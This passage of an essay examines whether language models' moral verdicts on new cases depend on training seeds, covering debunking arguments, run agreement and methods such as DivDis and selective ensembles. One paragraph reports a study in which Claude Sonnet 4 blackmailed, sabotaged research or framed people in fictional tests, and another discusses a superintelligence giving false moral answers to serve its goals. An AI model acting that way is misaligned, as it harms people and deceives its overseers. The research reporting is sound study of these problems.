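The seed decides the verdict in the two-weight model, but a language model can reason before it answers. It might find that its precedents fit two rules, evaluate arguments for each, and look for similar cases. If runs with different initial leanings reached the same verdict after reasoning, the seed would not have decided it.

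Reasoning can at least reveal that a verdict has no support. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe Sara, who has always believed that incest is wrong even when it harms nobody. During an ethics course, she realizes she can't think of any reason for or against this belief and becomes agnostic. They argue that her discovery gives her reason to doubt the belief's safety, since believing things for no reason is a very unsafe method. A network that found no reason to weigh consent above harm could likewise decline to judge the fight, and so avoid giving a lucky verdict.

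A run that gives consent three times as much weight as harm may also give more weight to arguments based on consent. If it uses the same weights to judge the arguments, it will reach its original verdict again. Reasoning can do more when it draws on something other than the disputed weights, such as a conflict among the network's own verdicts. A run that forbids the fight but permits boxing has to identify a relevant difference between them or change one of its verdicts. But the conflict alone doesn't show which verdict to change, and two runs could resolve it in opposite ways.

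The premise is plausible but still unproved for capable language models. Models designed to reason still changed about a fifth of their verdicts when only the instructions changed, but nobody seems to have tested whether reasoning removes differences between seeds.

### Does human upbringing face the same argument?

The luck argument can be applied to people without raising the same child twice. For example, a man may think a birth mother has a better claim to a child than the genetic mother, even though his earlier judgments about families fit either view. Had his parents talked more about ancestry, he would have favored the genetic mother. If his belief is true, he seems to have been as lucky as someone using a network whose seed happened to produce the right verdict.

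Entire cultures may differ in this way. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, who argue that cultural selection has produced different moral systems that all enable a society to function. If the same process could easily have given us other moral beliefs, we have reason to doubt that ours are safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept this inference. They deny only that we can draw it merely from learning that the explanation of our moral beliefs does not require them to be true.

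Human beliefs vary in how much they depend on chance. Evolution may have made nearly everyone believe that parents should feed their children, much as a shared bias can make every training run give the same answer. Beliefs that depend on a particular culture or family are more like verdicts that differ from run to run.

The luck argument threatens human moral knowledge too, but only where earlier cases leave the answer open. Many people would readily admit that they don't know which of the two mothers has the better claim, and if the argument is right, people who feel sure should be similarly modest. Some people may think this implication shows that the argument must be wrong, but accepting it means giving up much less than all moral knowledge.

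People with different upbringings live in the same society, and they can see from their disagreements that a question may be open. But when a developer trains one final model and gives everyone access to it, all users get answers from the same training run. Those answers may match even if a second seed would have led to the opposite verdict.

### When every run agrees

If every seed leads to the same true verdict, the verdict appears safe by Clarke-Doane's reasoning, because the moral truth could not have been different and the network could not easily have answered differently. The agreement argument therefore cannot rest on the assumption that unanimous verdicts are unsafe.

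This matters because Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle they call Modal Security, according to which evidence can undermine a belief only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Undermining evidence removes a belief's support without showing that the belief is false. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. On the standard view, beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive, because those truths could not have been false. Clarke-Doane adds that a stricter test would also threaten mathematics, since we would presumably have had the same mathematical beliefs even if, impossibly, the mathematical truths had been different.

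But a verdict can be unsafe even if every run agrees on it. In another of Clarke-Doane and Baras's examples, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck on the answer "prime" for the last ten. All ten were prime, but Jan's beliefs are unsafe because he could easily have entered other numbers, and the computer would have called those prime too. Nearly every BERT copy behaved similarly on passive sentences, answering that the hypothesis followed whether or not it did. Someone who happened to test the copies only on hypotheses that did follow would have seen them agree almost unanimously on the correct answer, even though their method was unsafe.

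If a computer is stuck on the answer "prime", we can detect the fault by entering a number we know is composite. We may not be able to check a network's verdict on an unprecedented moral case in the same way, because the most similar cases may be unprecedented too.

Critics of Modal Security have looked for examples in which even the similar answers could not have been wrong. In one example, Aya's computer correctly identifies prime numbers and would have given the same answers in every possible situation. She then learns that it used a random number generator. Some philosophers think her beliefs lose their justification even though they could not have been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that the example is barely coherent, because a generator that had to produce primes would not be random.

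A more ordinary comparison is the penalty on large weights that would keep a deleted program's surviving copy from affecting the verdict in any run, whether or not the copy matters morally. But a developer could easily have used no penalty, so the verdict may not be stable if the method is described broadly enough to include both options.

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, give a simpler example of how a belief can lose its support. Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and Ben assures her that Abe is reliable. Then Cas, whom she has excellent reason to trust, tells her not to trust Ben. Wanda has learned nothing bad about Abe, but she no longer has a good reason to believe him. Agreement between runs can work like Ben's assurance. If a user trusts a verdict only because the runs agree, and then learns that a shared bias would have made them agree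 whether or not the verdict was true, the user loses that reason for trusting it, even if it is true.

Korman and Locke also question how we could know that our moral beliefs are safe. To show that our belief that promises create obligations is safe, we might say that promises necessarily create obligations and that evolution was bound to make us think so. But the first claim is itself a moral belief. If evidence undermines our moral beliefs, it also undermines this defense of their safety. Similarly, a verdict of "permissible" that every seed produces may be safe if it is true, but nobody can use its safety to show that it is true.

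Philosophers still disagree about how evidence can undermine a belief. Korman and Locke think it can do so by showing that the belief has no explanatory connection to the truth. Clarke-Doane and Baras respond that a missing connection matters only because it usually means that the belief was formed by an unreliable method. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) argues that Modal Security is false if knowledge is an achievement of the believer's own virtues. The agreement argument doesn't depend on who is right, because its conclusion is only that agreement produced by such a cause was never evidence for the verdict.

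The argument's second premise, that the runs would agree whether or not the verdict was true, is easier to attack because it is hard to interpret if the truth could not have been different. We can avoid this problem by changing the runs' shared starting weights instead of the truth. In the two-weight model, this can turn a unanimous yes into a unanimous no. At most one of these verdicts is right, so unanimity alone does not distinguish true verdicts from false ones.

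But a shared cause can also be a good guide to the truth. Runs that all condemn a swindle do so because their training data contain many correct verdicts on swindles. On an unprecedented case, they might agree because they learned the same sound argument from the same books. The premise therefore needs support in each case, which requires finding out why the runs agree.

### Realism, constructivism and relativism

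The luck argument assumes that when two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. Moral realists accept this because they think moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes. On their view, a new seed can change the model's verdict on the fight but not whether the fight is permissible. If the runs split evenly on that question and it has an answer, half of them are wrong.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe constructivism as the view that moral facts are those a certain procedure would construct from the moral attitudes of actual people or other moral judges. They compare morality, on this view, to etiquette. Learning where our table manners came from doesn't show that we are mistaken about them, because our attitudes determine what good manners are.

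For a constructivist, disagreement between runs may show that the precedents don't settle the case. If no procedure applied to people's attitudes would produce a verdict on the fight, there is no right answer for either run to miss, but both would still be wrong to give a definite verdict. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* mentions John Hawthorne's related suggestion that believing a claim that is neither true nor false should count as a failed attempt at a true belief.

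However, a split is only weak evidence that no answer exists. Careful reflection on people's attitudes might produce a verdict where training did not. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but whose belief would not survive full information and the right process of reflection. On a constructivist view, that belief is false even though moral facts depend on attitudes, and a network's verdict can be false in the same way.

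Constructivists may also have more reason than realists to take unanimous verdicts seriously. If people's attitudes help determine the moral facts, agreement between runs may be evidence of those facts, provided it comes from what people wrote in the training data and not from the network's design or starting weights.

A relativist thinks verdicts are true or false only relative to a standard, so whether the luck argument applies depends on which standard we choose. If each run sets its own standard, both verdicts on the fight can be true, and both are safe because a new seed would change the standard along with the verdict. But someone deciding whether to take part in the fight probably wants to know what follows from her own standards, or her community's. The seed doesn't change these, so the luck argument applies.

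### Would capable minds converge?

The assumption that training does not favor the true verdict would be false if capable minds tended to converge on moral truth. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses an argument of this kind by Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the facts that matter for knowledge and learning to respond to those that matter for ethics may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it could be hard to remove a generally intelligent system's responsiveness to ethical features without damaging its other abilities.

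The idea is plausible because a system that predicts how people will react to a broken promise has to represent what they expected and what they have lost. These facts also help explain why breaking the promise was wrong. A more capable system would represent such facts more accurately. Networks trained from different seeds might then give increasingly similar and accurate moral verdicts. Their agreement would be evidence of truth because it would result partly from a shared ability to recognize moral reasons.

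Dung replies that understanding morality does not imply caring about it. He relies on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might be excellent at writing ethics papers. It might also be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since a machine with other goals would probably make fewer paperclips.

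This reply is about motives, whereas the luck and agreement arguments are about verdicts. Dung allows that a superintelligent system might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, so the reply leaves open whether capable systems would converge on correct moral judgments. But it shows that we could not trust such a system's answers merely because it knew the correct ones, since a false answer might serve its goals better.

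Olle Häggström has proposed that a superintelligent system would be motivated to act morally if there are objective moral truths, the system would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate. Dung objects that the second view concerns what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills without hesitation, the view implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment. On this account, a system could produce perfectly accurate verdicts and still have no moral knowledge, although its users might learn from it.

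Even if Railton's hypothesis is right, a system can respond to every relevant feature without giving each the right weight. In the two-weight model, runs with weights (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) both respond to consent and harm. But their outputs for the fight are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first run's verdict is "permissible" and the second's is "impermissible". Greater ability would undermine the luck argument only if it made the weights converge across runs, as well as making systems respond to both features.

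Convergence could also have causes other than truth. Two societies with opposite aims would both benefit from rules against theft, because people who can keep what they make are better able to pursue almost any goal. Capable minds might therefore agree on rules that are useful to everyone and still disagree about how to balance consent against harm. More accurate language models also share more errors, so their agreement could be mistaken. The hypothesis could still be right, but agreement among capable systems would not establish it.

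### Debunking a system's values

A debunking argument is an argument that our moral beliefs have an unsuitable origin. Dale and Saad illustrate the idea with a pill that makes people believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning about the pill removes the reason for holding the belief, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. Evolutionary debunkers claim that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so we should treat those values like the belief about baobabs.

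Dale and Saad examine what debunking arguments mean for attempts to give AI systems good values. If evolution distorted human preferences, a system trained to follow them could inherit the distortion. The most ambitious debunking arguments target all our values and would leave us with no way to identify better ones. Others target only some values, such as our bias toward our own species, and let us correct those using the rest. The luck and agreement arguments are limited in this way because they challenge verdicts on unprecedented cases and leave settled ones in place.

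A capable system could also apply debunking arguments to itself. It would know that people chose its initial values, and that people often influence one another's values in ways unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad worry that a system trained to reject bias against other species because that bias comes from tribal instincts might later reject the importance of friends and family on the same grounds. The training examples would fit both a cautious policy on debunking arguments and a sweeping one, so even a system's ability to criticize its own values could generalize in the wrong way. Dale and Saad prefer systems that change their values too little rather than too much, as long as people can correct them later.

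Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all members agreed. A simple version would use three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. By the agreement argument, a unanimous vote would be limited evidence, because the three copies would share their pretraining. A split vote would still be a reason to wait, since it would show that the answer depends on a system's starting outlook. They acknowledge that the proposal is less suitable where waiting is dangerous, as in combat or highway driving.

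## What could settle the verdicts that training leaves open?

Dale and Saad's parliament would wait after a split vote, but waiting helps only if somebody can later settle the question. Researchers have developed several ways to influence which rule a network learns. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from photographs, medical images and simple games, where someone already knows the right answer.

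### Tests before deployment

A developer can train several networks, run a stress test and keep the network that does best. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad studied this kind of selection in *Predicting is not Understanding*, using classifiers that look for tumors in microscope images. Accuracy on images from familiar hospitals did not predict accuracy at a new one. But accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, correlated almost perfectly (0.9987) with accuracy on the rest. A small labeled sample was therefore enough to pick a good network for that hospital. The best network for one new hospital was typically not the best for another, so the test has to resemble the setting where the network will be used.

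*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a stress test for values. It gives language models between 5 and 40 examples of a user's choices between AI tools, and in every example a moral value is paired with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test then swaps the pairings, so that the tool that avoids harm is informal and the one that promotes justice is formal.

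Nine models, the newest from April 2025, predicted the choice that matched the underlying value only 30% of the time. Giving them more examples made almost no difference, because every example fit both rules. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

These figures measure a bias, not an error rate, because the user may really care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value is not always the reasonable prediction. When they checked their materials with people, participants predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. A developer could find out what the user cares about by asking. If a stress test shows that one network follows consent and another follows harm, the developer has no such person to ask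 which network to deploy.

### Examples that separate the features

Developers can also change what networks learn by adding examples on which the candidate rules disagree. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had a large effect, as did giving networks center-embedded sentences to copy. Examples in a prompt can work the same way. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts whose examples fit several rules with prompts whose examples pointed to one rule, using the same test questions. The second kind gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. The researchers could choose such examples because they knew which rule they wanted.

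In the two-weight model, labeling the agreed fight "permissible", with a target of 1, leads every run to the weights (1, 0). With these weights, the output for the neighbor who secretly borrows a bicycle is −1, "impermissible", so labeling the fight also settles a case that the labeler may never have considered.

If that person also considers the secret loan permissible, no pair of weights fits both labels, because the outputs for the two cases always have opposite signs. A larger network could fit both, but it would still have to generalize to other cases, such as a fight that one person accepts only because he needs the money.

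### Training networks to disagree

Ordinary retraining may never produce the right rule if all the runs share a bias toward a simpler one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, showed this with photographs in which every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. A network could get every training label right by looking only at the background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Using a few labels to choose the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither had learned to rely on the bird.

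Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must classify the training photographs correctly. The heads also process unlabeled photographs that include the missing combinations, and training pushes their answers on these toward statistical independence. It does so by reducing the mutual information between each pair of heads:

I = Σ p(a, b) log(p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b)))

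Here p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b, and the sum covers every pair of answers. The result is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse the answer.

A person then labels the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis raised accuracy on the worst combination to 82.4%. But on a set of celebrity portraits with a weaker misleading correlation, it reached 55%, while an older method reached 81% when its developers could tune it using labels for each group.

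Teney and colleagues make networks differ in how they respond to changes in the input. A network's input gradient lists how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two networks with gradients g₁ and g₂, their method adds a penalty of

cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)²/(|g₁|²|g₂|²)

The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles. A further constraint favors sensitivity to realistic changes, because without it the networks can keep the penalty low by relying on different isolated pixels.

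They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to determine the label. Networks trained in the usual way used only one picture, a handwritten digit, and scored 50% on tests where one of the other three determined the label. After the researchers trained eight networks together with the penalty and then fine-tuned them, the best scores on those three tests were 91%, 81% and 67%. Networks trained directly on each test's own kind of data did about as well. But the scores assume that somebody with the right labels picks the best network for each test.

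For the two-weight moral learner, the gradient is the pair of weights. If neither weight can be negative, the only perfect solutions at right angles to each other are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method would find one learner that considers only consent and another that considers only harm. This exposes the ambiguity more reliably than a few random seeds, but it doesn't show which learner to keep. The right rule might also be a mixture such as (0.75, 0.25), which neither learner represents.

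DivDis also requires unlabeled photographs that include waterbirds on land. To use it for moral verdicts, somebody would first have to collect or imagine cases in which an act is harmful despite consent or harmless without it.

### Deferring when runs disagree

A developer can let the networks answer only when they agree, instead of choosing among them. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give a statistical rule for this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They train several networks, count the votes for the two most popular answers, and calculate how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided. If it would do so more than 5% of the time, the ensemble abstains.

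With ten runs, a 9–1 split passes the test (2.1%) and an 8–2 split fails (10.9%). With five runs, even a unanimous vote fails (6.25%), so an ensemble of that size can never return a verdict.

Black and colleagues prove that the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the one that training most often produces. For example, suppose 60% of all possible runs would call an act permissible. An ensemble of ten runs would then defer about 95% of the time and answer "impermissible" about 0.2% of the time.

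In tests on seven data sets, no two ensembles of ten networks gave conflicting answers. The ensembles abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in six of the data sets and on 29% in the seventh, a small collection of credit records.

Consistent answers could still be wrong. When recommending doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the ensembles deferred 5% of cases and got about 30% of the others wrong. They still made roughly 93% of the errors that a simple vote would have made.

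For example, suppose ten runs of the moral learner give consent weights of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, and the consent and harm weights sum to 1 in each run. The weight on the third input, which records whether a copy of the victim survives, starts at zero and stays there in every run. The table also includes a light sparring match, which scores −0.2 on the harm input because it causes only small bruises.

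| Case | Permissible | Impermissible | Chance of a split this lopsided from a fair coin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal imitates a grandson's voice to get money | 0 | 10 | 0.2% | Impermissible |
| Two adults agree to a light sparring match | 9 | 1 | 2.1% | Permissible |
| Two adults agree to a bare-knuckle fight | 6 | 4 | 75% | Defer |
| A neighbor secretly borrows a bicycle and returns it undamaged | 4 | 6 | 75% | Defer |
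| Someone deletes one of two identical conscious programs without consent | 0 | 10 | 0.2% | Impermissible |

The rule correctly identifies the fight and the bicycle loan as open. But suppose that deleting one of two copies is permissible. Then all the runs are wrong about it, and their vote is the same as their vote on the swindle.

Randomizing the third weight would help, but not reliably. If its starting values had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of runs would call the deletion permissible. A set of ten runs would still pass the test with the answer "impermissible" about half the time.

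The disagreements the rule detects therefore depend on what the developer varies. The pretraining seed usually mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in Yang and Park's networks and in reward-model ensembles, so a developer who repeats only the fine-tuning could be reassured by agreement that would disappear with a new pretraining run.

The people who receive the deferred cases may have no more precedents to go on than the networks had. But they can talk to the two fighters, postpone the decision or choose an option they can later reverse. These are good reasons to defer even if nobody yet knows the right verdict.

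### Training on principles and reasons

A label specifies which verdict a network should give, and a reason can also specify which feature the verdict depends on. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find the odd one out among several objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object differed in color, another in shape and another in texture.

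Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color. Agents that also learned to predict short explanations mentioning only one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had favored no feature. The explanations worked equally well for whichever feature the researchers picked, so they were a way to specify a rule but not evidence that the rule was right.

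*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a much larger system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

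A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked even better. The researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

This is good evidence that reasons help a model extend its values to unfamiliar situations. But blackmail and framing are familiar wrongs, like the telephone swindle, and Kutasov and colleagues were sure which behavior to encourage. An and Du also knew in advance which verdicts their chosen ethical theories were supposed to support. Neither experiment shows that reasons can settle a case where the accepted principles conflict.

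Written principles are also open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles.

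Nor does a principle's wording reveal what else will change when a model learns it. According to earlier work that Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite, training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues studied such side effects by training four language models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time. They then measured how training on each of 49 values affected the model's support for 66 values in situations where values conflicted. If a is a model's average support for a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is its support afterward, the effect is

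(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if support rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied each value predicted the effect better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation any such measure could have reached was 0.89. Developers can therefore predict some side effects before training from internal activity, but not from the text of their principles, and much remains unpredictable.

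A model might also learn from reasons to sound thoughtful without judging any better. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) calls this "moral ventriloquism". In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, practice at moral argument made verdicts steadier but no more accurate, which is consistent with moral ventriloquism.

Nobody seems to have measured whether training on reasons makes language models from different seeds agree more on new moral cases. Lampinen and colleagues used only three seeds for each type of explanation, too few to reveal rare exceptions.

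### Choosing without an answer key

A biopsy or the later course of an illness can show which network was right about a patient, but nothing comparable would show whether the fight was permissible. Even if we followed both fighters for years and learned how badly they were hurt and whether they regretted fighting, we would still have to decide how much their injuries and their consent matter, which is the question on which the runs differed.

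A developer could avoid the need for labels by using a training method known to favor the right rule. Yang and Park's work on city maps suggests how this might help. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the internal map that each network had formed in pretraining. Accuracy on familiar examples, which had been high for most networks, now ranged from 10% to 86%, and it became a better predictor of accuracy on new examples, with the correlation rising from 0.51 to 0.67.

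The method works because a network with an accurate map can learn the new task without changing it, and because the cities have true positions that make some maps more accurate than others. It is much less clear what would make one internal representation of consent and harm more accurate than another.

Teney and colleagues point out that useful assumptions are often specific to a task. Training on rotated pictures may help a network recognize flowers, but it can be a mistake with traffic signs, where the direction of an arrow matters. We can tell because we already know what the signs mean. To recommend an assumption for moral cases in the same way, we would need some independent knowledge of which moral rules are right.

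Developers can still choose a rule openly, for example by stating that the consent of two adults outweighs the harm they do to each other. The verdict on the fight would then depend on that rule rather than on a seed, and other people could examine and criticize the rule. This is an improvement even if the rule turns out to be wrong.

Disagreement between models can help them find the cases that need such a decision, and measuring it doesn't always require retraining. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, then compared the answers of 12 existing models. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. That is too many for people to consider one by one, but they could start with the largest disagreements.

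These disagreements also helped reveal problems in the written rules. The three judges assessed answers from five OpenAI models. Zhang and colleagues found that a majority of the judges faulted all five models on 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most. In many of these cases, the rules conflicted or were ambiguous.

The judges still faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least. A search for disagreement would have missed these failures. The researchers found them only because they had written rules to check the answers against.
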